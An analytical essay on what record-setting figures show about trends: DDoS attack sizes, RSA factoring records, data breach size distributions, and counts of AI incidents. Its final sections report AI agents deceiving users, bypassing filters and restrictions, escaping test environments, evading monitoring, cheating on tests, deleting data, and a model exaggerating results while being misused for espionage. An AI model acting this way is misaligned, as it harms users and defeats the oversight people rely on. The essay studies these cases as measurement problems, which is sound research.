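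Very large attacks may account for little of the total traffic. In the quarter, 251 attacks exceeded one terabit per second. An attack at that rate lasting 35 seconds delivers 4.4 terabytes, so 251 of them would deliver about 1.1 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Cloudflare blocked 273 petabytes at the network layer. Many of the 251 were probably larger or longer, but even ten times as much traffic would be only 4% of the total. A provider therefore needs enough reserve capacity for the largest attacks, but its bill for handling attack traffic depends mostly on smaller ones.

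The effect of police action is hard to judge from either kind of figure. Attack traffic peaked at 165 petabytes in April 2026, and network-layer traffic averaged 91 petabytes a month in the third quarter. Cloudflare suggests that the decline may reflect Operation PowerOFF, in which 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 users of attack-for-hire services, took down 53 web domains and made four arrests.

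The number of attacks nevertheless kept rising in the third quarter, and The Hacker News links the increase to services of the same kind. The police may have removed the services that sent the most traffic and left many smaller ones. Attackers may also have changed their methods, or April may have been unusual for reasons that would have passed anyway.

It is also unclear how much the March action against four botnets contributed to the later fall in giant attacks. New botnets, including Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot, had appeared by the third quarter. The record of 31.4 terabits can't be used to measure the action's effect, because a record stays the same when giant attacks become less common.

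All these counts come from Cloudflare, which sees only attacks on its own network and customers. Its total can rise because attackers are busier or because it has more customers. Cloudflare must also decide where one attack ends and the next begins, a boundary Salvador calls "surprisingly blurry". If a botnet strikes the same website in five bursts, counting each burst separately makes attacks look five times as common and much shorter.

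Even the records depend on who is measuring. Salvador's chart for requests per second peaks at 201 million, about half the size of the attack that Google reported in 2023, because it uses only Cloudflare's data for the last two years. Counts also depend on definitions. Yoachimik and Pacheco reported 14 "hyper-volumetric" attacks a day in the third quarter of 2025, or nearly 1,300 in total. The count of 251 a year later does not necessarily mean that attacks fell by four fifths, because Cloudflare's "hyper-volumetric" category can also include attacks that exceed a limit on packets or requests instead of bits.

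### Why records guided the choice of RSA keys

The cryptographic system RSA protects messages and verifies digital signatures. Each user publishes a large number, N, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor N into those primes can read the user's messages and forge signatures. A longer N is harder to factor but makes every use of RSA slower.

An attacker can also store an encrypted message and try to decrypt it later with better methods and computers. A key chosen today must therefore withstand attack for as long as the message has to stay secret, which may be decades. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so nobody can prove how long a key will last.

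Thomé (2024), in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, says cryptographers can judge how hard a larger computation would be by extrapolating from known computations with a running-time formula, simulating the larger computation, or improving the software and carrying it out. Thomé, who helped to set two of the records, says people rarely take simulations seriously. Real computations run into obstacles that simulations miss, such as far more intermediate data than anyone expected. A factoring record is convincing because the factors are hard to find, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together.

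### Brent's formula

In 2000, the largest number anyone had factored with a general method had 155 decimal digits, or 512 bits. *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (Brent, 2000) used records going back to 1964 to estimate when longer numbers would be factored.

The fastest known general method, the number field sieve, takes a time roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

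Brent assumed that computing power would keep growing exponentially, so its logarithm would rise in a straight line over time. The logarithm of the work needed is the expression inside the brackets. Its last factor changes very slowly, so Brent treated it as constant, and ln N is proportional to the number of digits, D. The cube root of D should therefore also rise in a straight line. Fitted to the records, the line was

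D^(1/3) = (Y − 1928.6)/13.24,

where Y is the year. A 768-bit number has 232 digits, whose cube root is 6.145. Multiplying by 13.24 and adding 1928.6 gives 2010. A 1024-bit number has 309 digits, which gives 2018. For a 2048-bit number, with 617 digits, the formula gives 2041.

Someone choosing a key in 2000 to protect a secret for 20 years could have used the formula in reverse. It gives 329 digits for 2020, or about 1,093 bits, so a 1024-bit key would have been slightly too short.

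The table compares the formula with public records. Its dates are in decimal years, so 2010.9 means late 2010.

| Number factored | Digits | Bits | Date from formula | Actual date | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 155 | 512 | 1999.7 | August 1999 | 0 |
| RSA-200 | 200 | 663 | 2006.0 | May 2005 | About half a year early |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 768 | 2010.0 | December 2009 | 0 |
| RSA-240 | 240 | 795 | 2010.9 | November 2019 | 9 |
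| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | 2012.0 | February 2020 | 8 |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | 2013.1 | September 2026 | 14 |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | 2014.2 | September 2026 | 13 |
| Any 1024-bit RSA key | 309 | 1024 | 2018.1 | None made public by early December 2026 | At least 8 |

The formula was accurate for nearly a decade. The 2006 thesis *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm* described the forecasts for 2010 and 2018 as on track. The 2010 forecast was correct almost to the month, but the next record came nine years late.

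Brent introduced the 2018 date with "for what it is worth", and noted that growth in computing power alone would add only three or four digits a year. The historical trend line implied six or seven because it also reflected better algorithms, and he doubted that algorithms would improve that much again. The record grew by 7.5 digits a year from 1999 to 2009 and by fewer than two a year from 2009 to 2020.

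His advice on keys was also more cautious than the formula. He wrote that 1024-bit keys should remain secure for at least 15 years, until 2015, unless someone found a better algorithm or built a practical quantum computer.

As far as the public record shows, the formula erred on the safe side. An organisation that replaced its 1024-bit keys before 2018 accepted somewhat slower computations a few years earlier than it may have needed to. Sizing a network from the trend in request rates would have been a mistake in the other direction, leaving far too little capacity for the attacks of 2023.

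### How effort shapes the record

The formula assumes that people keep using the best available computers to attempt new records. Thomé's figures suggest that effort did not keep up with improvements in hardware. Factoring RSA-768 in 2009 took about 1,500 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. RSA-240, although longer, took about 1,000 core-years in 2019, with better software and newer, faster processors.

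Better software made a large difference. Thomé and his colleagues tested this on a related problem, the discrete logarithm, which others had solved for a 232-digit number in 2016. The team's 240-digit computation was about 2.25 times as hard but would have taken 25% less time on the same type of hardware, a threefold gain in efficiency.

Thomé gives a practical reason for the lack of new records. A computation of this size takes months of difficult work, often on borrowed machines, and yields only a paper or two. In 2024 he thought there might not be many more records.

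Two factoring records came in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260, as Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored*. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Thomé estimated that factoring RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as RSA-250. Users of Hacker News, a discussion forum separate from The Hacker News, quoted Lu as saying that the work was equivalent to 13.5 years on one GPU, the type of chip used for AI, and would cost about $400,000 at market prices. The computation ran on spare capacity that his company could not use for anything else.

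A commenter on the same forum pointed out that going from RSA-250 to RSA-260 had taken six years, and said progress was "slowing down, not speeding up". Within days, on 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with help from the company's model Claude, as he describes in *RSA-896* (2026). Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis too used idle GPUs.

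Neither record needed a mathematical breakthrough. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. RSA-896 is about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260 by the running-time formula, and it took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years, so the computing time was close to what the old method should need. The amount of expert labour needed may have changed more, since Claude did some of the work that had made these records unattractive to academics.

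The same arithmetic gives a rough price for factoring a 1024-bit key. By the formula, this is about 30 times as hard as factoring RSA-896, which implies 900 GPU-years, or $27 million at Lu's price. If all the work could be divided among 10,000 GPUs, it would take about a month. One stage, solving an enormous system of equations, needs closely connected machines and might take longer. But many governments and the largest AI companies could afford the attempt.

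A forecaster with only the list of records would get very different dates for factoring a 1024-bit number. At the average pace since December 2009, it would happen around 2044. Brent's line allows about four years between numbers of 270 and 309 digits, which points to 2030. The cost estimate suggests that someone could do it now. The first two dates partly reflect how often people have tried, while the cost estimate depends only on the method and the price of computing.

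That estimate extends the formula by a factor of 30, and the formula becomes much less reliable when extended further. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) uses it to estimate that a 2048-bit key is 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896. Thomé does not trust such extrapolations. The formula contains an error term that approaches zero as N goes to infinity, but nobody knows how large it is for numbers used in practice. He thinks existing software can support estimates up to 1024 bits and that beyond this "all bets are off".

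### Attacks that a factoring record leaves out

An attacker may not need to factor a key. In September 2026, Schneier (2026) described researchers who had forged 1024-bit RSA signatures without finding the primes. The forgery took 1,380 core-years, less than half of what factoring RSA-250 had taken six years earlier. The method dates from 2007 and works only on signatures without padding, extra formatting that RSA signatures normally include. In systems that omit it, 1024-bit signatures became unsafe while the factoring record was still below 900 bits.

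Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the cost further in November. They found cheaper ways to forge signatures and to factor the keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) says the work cut computing costs by a factor of 3.5, but that one forgery takes four billion requests. An attacker would presumably have to send these to the device that holds the key, which would be hard to do unnoticed. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs.

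None of this changed the factoring record, because DeepMind reduced the resources needed for an attack without publishing the factors of a longer number. Someone who followed only the record would have missed that 1024-bit keys had become less secure.

### Why public records give only a lower bound

The factorisation of RSA-896 proves that people can factor some 896-bit numbers. Some may be able to factor longer numbers, even though nobody has publicly done so. Academics may lack the money or interest, and an intelligence agency that could factor 1024-bit keys would gain more from reading messages than from announcing it. In 2024 Thomé considered the computing power of states a more concrete risk than quantum computers. He also warned that a mathematical breakthrough would go mostly unnoticed if its discoverer kept it secret.

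The difference mattered in late November 2026, when rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the claim. The public factoring record was 896 bits, and it would have been the same whether or not the rumour was true. A company could prove it had broken a 2048-bit key by publishing the key's two prime factors, but nobody could prove that no such key had been broken.

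On 2 December, American agencies said AI companies had told them of findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, notes that the agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat. No public evidence shows that anyone has broken 2048-bit RSA. A panel of cryptographers had already published an initial assessment of findings by Anthropic, but those findings concerned lattice cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. Factoring records have no bearing on the security of those methods.

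## Whether data breaches were getting larger

In 2015, attackers stole 80 million records from the American health insurer Anthem, and the US government's personnel office announced the loss of 21.5 million. Security companies were already reporting that breaches were getting worse. Two research teams tested that claim on data from roughly the same years. One found no growth in breaches, while the other found that the largest were growing quickly. Both teams also made forecasts, which can now be checked against later breaches.

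### A middle that did not move

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, used a public list of American data breaches kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit. By September 2015 the list held 4,571 breaches going back to 2005, 2,253 of them with an estimate of the number of records exposed. The researchers fitted more than 20 kinds of distribution to these sizes, and only the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, passed their test of fit.

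The study separated malicious breaches, such as hacking and theft by insiders, from negligent ones, such as lost laptops. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records. One standard deviation on the logarithmic scale was a factor of about 27, so roughly two thirds of these breaches exposed between 120 and 83,000 records.

To look for a trend, they let the centre of the bell curve, μ, change with time t:

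μ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + …

Extra terms always improve the fit, if only by following chance bumps in the data. Edwards and colleagues therefore chose the version with the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2L,

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of breaches and L is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits. With 781 malicious breaches, each extra term has to raise L by at least 3.3 to earn its place. The best version had no time terms at all, for malicious and negligent breaches alike. The number of breaches per day was also steady.

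The researchers attributed the apparent growth to the heavy-tailed distribution of breach sizes. The security company Symantec had reported a 493% rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, but its count included 200 million records from a breach that was later revised to 3.1 million. Correcting this one entry cut the rise to 282%. In simulations where the underlying distribution stayed the same from year to year, a rise of that size occurred in 17.6% of years.

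Edwards and colleagues also looked at just the breaches of 500,000 records or more, and again found no trend. But their curve departed from the data above a million records. They suggested that this could reflect noise, a different process behind the largest breaches, or more complete reporting of them.

### A tail that grew

In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) merged two databases covering all countries from 2000 to April 2015, then modelled the 619 breaches since 2007 that had exposed more than 50,000 records. Fewer than a tenth of breaches were that large, but those breaches accounted for 99% of the records exposed.

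The model was a truncated Pareto distribution, a power law with a ceiling. The chance that a large breach exceeds x records is

((x/u)^(−a) − (ν/u)^(−a)) / (1 − (ν/u)^(−a)),

where u is 50,000, ν is the ceiling and a is the tail exponent. The researchers let a change steadily over time, and it fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. With a ceiling of 224 million, their estimate for 2015, that change raises the chance of a large breach exceeding 10 million records from 4% to 10%.

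They estimated the upper limit by applying the threshold method to the logarithms of the 50 largest breaches, all above about 5.4 million records. The estimated shape parameter ξ was −0.78, and a negative value implies that a limit exists. In the best-fitting version, the limit grew in proportion to t^0.83, with t counted in years from the start of 2007. Between April 2015 and April 2020, t rises from 8.3 to 13.3, which raises the limit by 48%. They therefore forecast that a maximum of about 200 million records would grow by half in five years.

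The number of large breaches stayed at about 76 a year, so in this model all the growth came from increases in their size. Wheatley and colleagues called the typical breach "a completely inadequate concept" for judging the risk.

### How far the two findings conflict

| | Edwards and colleagues | Wheatley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | All |
| Period modelled | 2005 to September 2015 | 2007 to April 2015 |
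| Smallest breach included | Any with a known size | 50,000 records |
| Number of breaches | 2,253 | 619 |
| Curve | Log-normal (skewed for negligent breaches) | Power law with a ceiling |
| What could change over time | Centre of the curve | Tail exponent and ceiling |
| Growth in size | None | Heavier tail, rising ceiling |

These findings conflict much less than they appear to. If a tenth of all breaches exceed 50,000 records, the fall in the exponent raises the number above 10 million from about four in every 1,000 breaches to about ten, and the median need not change. Edwards and colleagues' main model was also poorly suited to detecting such a change, because raising μ multiplies the size of every breach by the same factor.

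Their separate test of breaches above 500,000 records is harder to reconcile with a growing tail, but it had only 93 malicious and 121 negligent cases, and the criterion is strict. In Wheatley and colleagues' data on 619 breaches, letting the exponent fall raised L by 3.7, and the criterion would have required 3.2. About two thirds of those breaches were American. In a sample the size of that American subset, the same trend would raise L by only about 2.4, short of the 3.0 required. A test using American data and this criterion could easily have missed a real trend.

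More data later supported growth, but only in hacks by outsiders. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) studied 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records up to September 2017. Breaches of more than 50,000 records had still not become more frequent overall. The frequency of hacks by outsiders had grown by 8% a year for those above 10,000 records and 19% a year for those above a million.

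If the only change had been that hackers made more attempts, both rates should have been about the same. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007), so the tail for hacks had become heavier as well. Breaches from lost hardware, accidental disclosures and theft by insiders did not clearly grow in size. Edwards and colleagues' malicious group combined 469 hacks with 282 insider breaches and 30 card frauds, which would have diluted any trend in hacking.

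In the 2019 paper, a log-normal tail and a power law with a ceiling fitted the data on hacks since 2014 about equally well, so the choice of curve mattered less than it had seemed to.

### Scoring the forecasts

Edwards and colleagues put the chance of an American breach of at least 10 million records at 53.6% in the year from 15 September 2015. Their fitted curves roughly reproduce this figure. About 73 malicious breaches a year, each with a 0.7% chance of being that large, give an expected 0.51 such breaches a year, and negligent breaches add about 0.25. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.76), or 53%.

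The estimate was fragile. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Schneier's *Are Data Breaches Getting Larger?* (2015), put the same chance at 31%. The expected number of such breaches doubled between the two versions, from 0.37 a year to 0.77, although neither found a trend.

The forecast came true within three weeks. On 1 October 2015, the credit agency Experian disclosed the theft of data on about 15 million people who had applied for service from the phone company T-Mobile. The forecast should be judged by the date of disclosure because the model used the dates when breaches became public.

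The second forecast was a 25.7% chance of a breach of at least 80 million records within three years. In September 2016, a week after the first year ended, Yahoo disclosed the theft of data from at least 500 million accounts in 2014. That December it disclosed a separate breach of a billion accounts, and in October 2017 it raised that figure to all three billion. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) dates this larger breach to 2013. Both Yahoo breaches therefore happened before the forecast period but became public during it. The credit agency Equifax was breached in mid-2017 and disclosed it that September. Its count of people affected soon reached 145.5 million, so the breach meets the forecast whether dated by occurrence or by disclosure.

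| Forecast | Judged by disclosure | Judged by when the breach happened |
|---|---|---|
| 53.6% chance of a US breach of 10 million records by September 2016 | Happened (Experian) | Experian's breach began before the period |
| 25.7% chance of a US breach of 80 million records by September 2018 | Happened (Yahoo, Equifax) | Happened (Equifax) |
| Ceiling of about 200 million records in 2015, rising by half in five years | Broken in 2016 (Yahoo) | Already broken in 2013 (Yahoo) |

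An event with a 25.7% chance often happens, so one occurrence is weak evidence against the model. The number and size of the breaches are stronger evidence. The forecast implies about 0.3 breaches of 80 million records in three years, but at least two companies disclosed one. Under the forecast, the chance of two or more was about 4%, and the chance of a breach of three billion records was roughly 1 in 300. The log-normal curve was about right for typical breaches but underestimated the probability of very large ones.

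Wheatley and colleagues' model would have done better on the same questions. If American breaches followed the model's worldwide size distribution for 2015, the roughly 50 large breaches a year would include about five above 10 million records and one above 80 million. At those rates, the first event is almost certain and the second has a 96% chance. The 2019 paper's trend for American hacks also implies that around 2016 there were about six hacks a year above 10 million records.

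However, the ceiling they estimated for 2015 was already too low when they published it. The Yahoo breach of 2013, which nobody had yet disclosed, was about 15 times as large. They had relied on 50 known breaches, and their estimate stayed close to the largest of them. They did warn that "this upper limit may not be entirely valid", noting that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users. The size of the largest databases would have been a better guide to the largest possible breach. The 2019 paper assumed a maximum of ten billion records.

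The forecast of the total number of records breached was also too low. The version with a growing ceiling predicted 3.6 billion worldwide from 2007 to the end of 2017. The 2019 paper's figures for the United States alone add up to 10.4 billion from 2005 to September 2017. Excluding Yahoo's three billion leaves 7.4 billion, about twice the forecast.

Someone tracking only the largest known breach would also have been misled. The largest in Edwards and colleagues' data was the theft of 130 million card numbers from Heartland, a payment processor, disclosed in 2009. They cited its age as support for their finding that breaches had not grown. By then attackers had already carried out a larger breach at Yahoo, but the public did not learn of it for more than a year.

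### From records to money

A breach ten times as large usually costs less than ten times as much. Edwards and colleagues compared a flat cost of $201 per record with a formula in which cost is proportional to the number of records raised to the power of 0.76. For ten million records, the flat rate gives $2 billion and the formula about $440 million. Their forecast of the total cost over three years ranged from $4 billion to $179 billion, largely because of this choice. The number of stolen records can therefore have a heavier tail than the losses, and the two can follow different trends.

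Eling and colleagues studied data breaches in three databases running to about 2020. After correcting for late reports, they found that malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades. The distribution of records per malicious breach had shifted towards smaller breaches, but its upper tail had become fatter. They suggest that small firms, which hold fewer records, had increasingly become victims.

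Their evidence on financial losses was less clear. Losses from malicious incidents shifted upwards after 2018 in one database but not in another. Most of the tail exponents they estimated were below 1, so the average past loss would be a poor basis for an insurance premium.

The largest recent study of trends in losses found the reverse of the 2015 pattern. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute and sponsored by the US government's cybersecurity agency, analysed publicly reported incidents from 2008 to 2024. The table gives its estimates for the start and end of that period, in 2024 dollars.

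| Type of incident | Median loss | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All | $190,000 to $2.9 million | $6.0 million to $28.5 million |
| Ransomware | $156,000 to $3.2 million | $5.0 million to $27.6 million |
| System intrusion | $645,000 to $1.3 million | $221 million to $7.4 million |
| Accidental disclosure and insider misuse | $150,000 to $6,900 | $2.3 million to $1.6 million |

Between 2008 and 2024, the median loss rose 15-fold while the 90th percentile rose less than fivefold, so the 90th percentile fell from 32 times the median to ten times. An analyst who modeled only the tail would have missed most of the change.

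Median and extreme losses diverged most for system intrusions, the category closest to hacking. The median loss doubled, while the 90th percentile fell by 97%. An insurer covering only very large losses would have seen the problem shrink, even though the typical victim was losing more. Cyentia Institute calls the fall "curious" and does not explain it.

How much the median rose is uncertain. The median for 2015–2024 as a whole was only $603,000, so the $2.9 million figure depends heavily on the latest incidents, and reports of those were still coming in. The study also covers mainly direct costs that appear in public records. A 90th percentile can fall even if the single worst loss grows, so these figures don't show that the most extreme losses have stopped rising.

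Insurance claims point to a more recent decline. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reported that the severity of its customers' claims fell by more than half in the first half of 2025, and that claims above €1 million became about 30% less frequent. The insurer attributes the decline to larger companies' spending on security. Smaller firms may not have seen the same improvement. The Cyentia Institute estimates that the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled since 2008 for firms with revenue below $100 million, but has fallen for those above $100 billion.

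## Whether incident and misuse records show a trend

Counts of AI incidents, like counts of data breaches, can include only the incidents people know about. Yahoo's largest breach took place in 2013, but outsiders couldn't count it until Yahoo disclosed it three years later. Several counts of AI incidents reached record highs in 2026, either because AI systems were causing more problems or because more people were using them and looking for problems.

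### How an event becomes an entry

An event enters a database only if it happens, someone notices it, someone reports it and it meets the database's rules. The expected count is therefore

C = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where N is the number of true events, p₁ is the chance that someone notices an event, p₂ is the chance that someone then reports it, and p₃ is the chance that the report meets the rules.

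Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 incidents in a year. People notice 10% of them and report 20% of those, and half of the reports meet a database's rules for inclusion, so the database gains 100 entries. The next year AI systems cause another 10,000 incidents, but people notice 20% and report 40% of those. If half of the reports again qualify, the database gains 400 entries, even though the number of incidents did not change.

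The worst recorded case would probably be more severe too, typically four times as severe under a power law with an exponent of 1 and twice as severe under one with an exponent of 2.

Serious events are usually easier to notice than minor ones, but that calculation treats them as equally noticeable. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 events are serious, and 80 of those enter the database each year, along with 0.5% of minor events in the first year and 5% in the second. The number of entries rises from about 130 to 575, while the worst case stays about the same and the serious share falls from 62% to 14%. So if the serious share of a growing list holds steady or rises, better detection of minor events can't be the whole explanation.

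The number of true events also depends on how much people use the models, because it equals the number of uses multiplied by the rate of events per use. If use triples while the rate halves, the number of events rises by 50%. A government deciding how many investigators to hire needs the number of events, but someone asking whether models are becoming safer needs the rate.

Incident counts also depend on the source. One study identified only four of its 307 incidents in company filings, so a count based on filings alone would have missed nearly 99% of them.

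### Two databases with different rules

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Human editors review each submission. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the database had 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024.

The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, but most of them concern earlier events. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the entries with the date of each event. Of the first 122, 41 concern events from those three months and 47 concern events from before 2026. At least 37 concern events from 2025, enough to raise that year's total by a tenth. The most recent year's total will therefore tend to be too low until the editors add that year's remaining incidents.

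The editors' research can also produce a cluster. Fifteen of the new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around an election there, Atherton worked backwards through local news coverage and found real cases that the international press had mostly ignored. These entries don't show that Kosovo had a sudden wave of AI incidents, and Atherton warns against reading the clusters that way.

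The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a much longer list, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to actual harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. The entries come from news stories, which language models sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

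These rules cover a wide range of events. One hazard from December is Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction. The OECD also lists job cuts at Barclays as an incident, because the bank's use of AI contributed to them.

One event can also become several entries. The monitor adds news articles to an event for only four days, and OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is an entry about Congress's reaction to AI models breaking into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. The break-ins had already been in the news, so the monitor may have counted them twice. A single entry can also cover many cases, as OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) does with more than 300.

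| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Harm or near harm | Actual harm, or a plausible risk of it |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Where cases come from | Submissions and editors' research | News articles |
| Latest total | Entry numbers up to 1697 in September 2026 | About 19,565 in December 2026 |
| Recent rate | 362 incidents in 2025 | 435 incidents in January 2026, a monthly record |
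| Main source of error | Late entries and uneven research | Repeated stories and broad rules |

The entry number in the table comes from the front page of the AI Incident Database. That month's additions included events from 2022 and 2024.

Both sources show a sharp increase in reported incidents, as Stanford HAI concludes, but they are not independent because both depend heavily on the news. A newspaper that assigns more reporters to AI raises both counts. OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show that AI has become safer, since a large increase in articles about new products and stock prices would have the same effect.

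A survey avoids some of these problems because a known number of organisations answer the same question. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents seem to have become more frequent at organisations that already had them, without spreading to more organisations. The survey left out China and could not count incidents that nobody noticed.

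### The Loss of Control Observatory

The most widely reported record of 2026 came from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Observatory with funding from AISI. It looks for cases in which AI systems deceived their users, ignored instructions or got around restrictions. The Observatory logged 306 cases in July, almost double June's 158, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

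*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used software to search X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search found 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them, and a stronger one scored those that remained from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

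The monthly number rose from 65 at the start of the study to 319 at the end. July's total was slightly lower than one the Observatory's founders had already published. Daily averages make the figures easier to compare. The last row comes from DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026).

| Period | Incidents | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 | Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
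| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 | Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 | Sina |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 | Sina |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | About 339 | 11.3 | DoNews |

If the Observatory still counts as it did in the study, reports rose fivefold over the winter, fell by about half by June and then recovered. The new record was only 13% above the March level. "Almost double June" is accurate, but it compares the record with a low point. The record was for any 30-day run, which is easier to break than a record for calendar months because a new run ends every day.

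The fivefold rise over the winter is too large to be chance. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with two other trends. Posts that passed the first filter increased by a factor of 1.7, and posts that reacted negatively to AI by a factor of 1.3, so general complaining about AI can't explain the rise.

False alarms can't explain the growth either, though they may account for part of the total. The researchers tested the scoring model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to reveal a rare error. If the model wrongly accepted one post in 1,000, it would add about 31 false reports in the first month and 53 in the last. These would be a large part of the first month's count but would make the growth look slower than it was.

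The data can't separate several explanations for the increase. Over the winter, developers released a series of models and tools that could act on a user's computer, which led many more people to use AI agents. If agent use grew fivefold, the rate of reported incidents per use did not change. Users may also have learned which screenshots attract attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say they lack a count of the interactions in which nothing went wrong.

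According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), a growing proportion of incidents in the Observatory's later reports fall into the higher severity classes. If people were just reporting more trivial cases, that proportion should have fallen. The finding suggests a real change, either in the models or in the access that people give them. This evidence is weaker because, in the original study, a high severity score also required convincing evidence, so better screenshots could raise the score.

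The highest-scoring incident did less harm than some that scored lower. An agent had offered code to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. This was the only incident to score 8, and none scored 9. Another agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work, and a third transferred about $270,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger. Those two incidents did more harm, but they could have been mistakes.

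Typical incidents were much less serious. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score, and most of the harm was limited or easy to undo. Eastern Eye describes an agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for an Australian gym class so its user could have the place.

The true number of such events is certainly higher than the Observatory's count, which includes an event only if someone notices the problem, understands it and posts about it on X. Most of the reports come from software developers. The count misses events that employees can't post about because their companies forbid sharing screenshots, as well as cases where a user believed the AI system's lie.

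### What companies find in their own logs

AI companies can search their own records for incidents without waiting for complaints. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, most of them not known to have caused harm (summarised in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The episodes included attempts to get around restrictions, escape from test environments and evade monitoring. Some occurred in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and others in the real world.

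The Observatory's total of 1,664 by early August is only a few per cent of this figure, but the public may see a larger share of incidents than that. The companies' figure includes experiments, which the Observatory tries to exclude, and may also include many failed attempts.

The two counts also use different units. Parekh reports that OpenAI's agents sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site between April and June, bypassing a filter meant to stop them. Those requests could be counted as one incident or as more than 16,000. In another case, agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public websites, which could count as one leak or 53.

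The tens of thousands of episodes don't show a trend, because nobody has published a comparable figure for an earlier year. They do show that the companies found a great deal once they looked. Searching can raise a count quickly. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Volunteers then began searching for other sites and finding them, which raised the number of known sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

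Published lists of notable cases have a different bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests of AI models. METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and picked the ones it considered most interesting. The list is a good guide to the kinds of things agents do, but not to how often they do them or how bad a typical case is.

### The espionage campaign and ordinary misuse

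*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a record case of misuse. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, so the attackers had to check them.

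The report established that a capable group could hand most of an intrusion to an AI model, but it could not show how common such campaigns were. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models and can report only the misuse it catches.

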